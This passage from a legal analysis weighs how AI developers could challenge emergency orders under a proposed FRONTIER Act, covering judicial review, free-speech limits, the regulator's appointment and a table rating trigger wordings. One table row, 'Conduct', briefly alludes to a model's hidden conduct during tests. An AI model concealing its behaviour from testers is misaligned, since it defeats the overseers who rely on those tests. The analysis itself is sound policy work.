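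*Touby* only partly supports this arrangement. The drug law in that case also barred courts from reviewing a temporary ban, but the government conceded that a defendant could challenge the ban when prosecuted for breaking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not dispute the validity of a final order in an enforcement case. It also could not safely ignore a provisional order and argue later, since disobeying for 45 days could cost $450 million. A drafter could fix much of this problem by letting a court review a provisional order within, say, ten days, even if only for clear error.

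The free speech argument would also be strongest during this period. *Freedman* requires prompt access to a judge, so 45 days without one would be hard to defend if a court decided that the order restrained speech.

Once the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. This is the ordinary standard in administrative cases, and it gives the Secretary a fair chance of winning on technical judgments. The court would still decide for itself what "material" and "impending" mean. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the court would owe the government no deference on any question.

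A court case might easily take longer than the 90-day limit on an order, but each renewal would need a new finding, which the developer could also challenge. Courts also sometimes decide disputes about expired orders if the same dispute is likely to recur and each order would expire before a court could rule.

The Secretary's duty to apply any published assessment methods might discourage the Secretary from publishing them, because a developer could challenge a decision that departed from those methods but would have no such ground if none were published. A fixed deadline for publishing the methods would remove the incentive to withhold them.

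Developers might also challenge the new regulator's appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary for AI Security, on whom much of the bill depends. The Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which the Constitution permits only for officers supervised by someone else. The Under Secretary probably qualifies. Emergency orders might survive even if a court struck down the appointment, because the Secretary alone would issue them and would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

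*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) matters less than its prominence suggests. The Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial. An order to stop using a model is not a penalty, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Attorney General seek fines in federal court, where a jury is available.

### Ratings

The ratings below are the author's judgment. "High" means a developer would have a good chance of winning on that ground, and "low" means it would probably lose. The four old phrases are rated as an official would have to use them today, under their existing statutes. If Congress copied one into a law about AI, its rating in the second column would fall to low. The six rewordings keep the specimen clauses' definition of grave harm.

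| Wording | Statutory reach | Delegation | Vagueness | Reasons and evidence | No prior hearing | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imminent hazard" | High: covers cargo, pesticides and goods | Low: *Touby* upheld similar words | Low: most of the statutes define it | High: harm must be likely soon | Low: urgency is part of the finding | Medium: a halt also stops lawful answers |
| "Unsafe condition" | High: covers transport | Low: engineering practice guides it | Medium: nobody has defined a safe model | Medium: the flaw is easier to prove than the danger | High if used alone: no urgency needed | Low: concerns a fault, not information |
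| "Adequate protection" | High: covers nuclear power | Medium: AI has no rules to give it content | Medium: no baseline | Medium: depends on published standards | Medium: needs a separate finding of urgency | Medium: approval before release may be a prior restraint |
| "Unreasonable risk" | High: covers chemicals and goods | Low: courts know the phrase | Medium: the role of benefits is unclear | High: may require study of milder measures | Medium: the risk need not be urgent | Medium: a ban affects lawful uses |
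| "Imminent", applied to the risk | Low: names AI models | Low: Congress defines the harm | Low: penalties follow a specific order | Medium: "material" still needs proof | Medium: a present risk may leave time for notice | Medium: depends on the danger |
| "May present" | Low: names AI models | Medium: covers nearly every frontier model | Medium: little to limit officials | Low: reasonable suspicion is enough | Medium: more likely to halt a safe model | High: restricts speech on suspicion |
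| Listed capability | Low: the list settles it | Medium: the agency writes the list | Low: the threshold is public | Low: a test score proves it | Medium: a score does not show urgency | High: may target information |
| Capability without safeguards | Low: the list settles it | Medium: the agency also describes the attacker | Low if the description is clear | Medium: results vary with the tester's skill | Medium: the developer must prove safety | Medium: targets information, but repair ends the order |
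| Conduct | Medium: disputes over what counts as a test | Low: an event must come first | Medium: "hidden" is broad | Low: records prove it | Medium: some concealment is trivial | Low: concerns what the model did |
| Compliance | Low: the duties are explicit | Low: officials check set duties | Low: developers know what is due | Low: the failure is on record | High: late paperwork is rarely an emergency | Medium: high if it requires approval before release |
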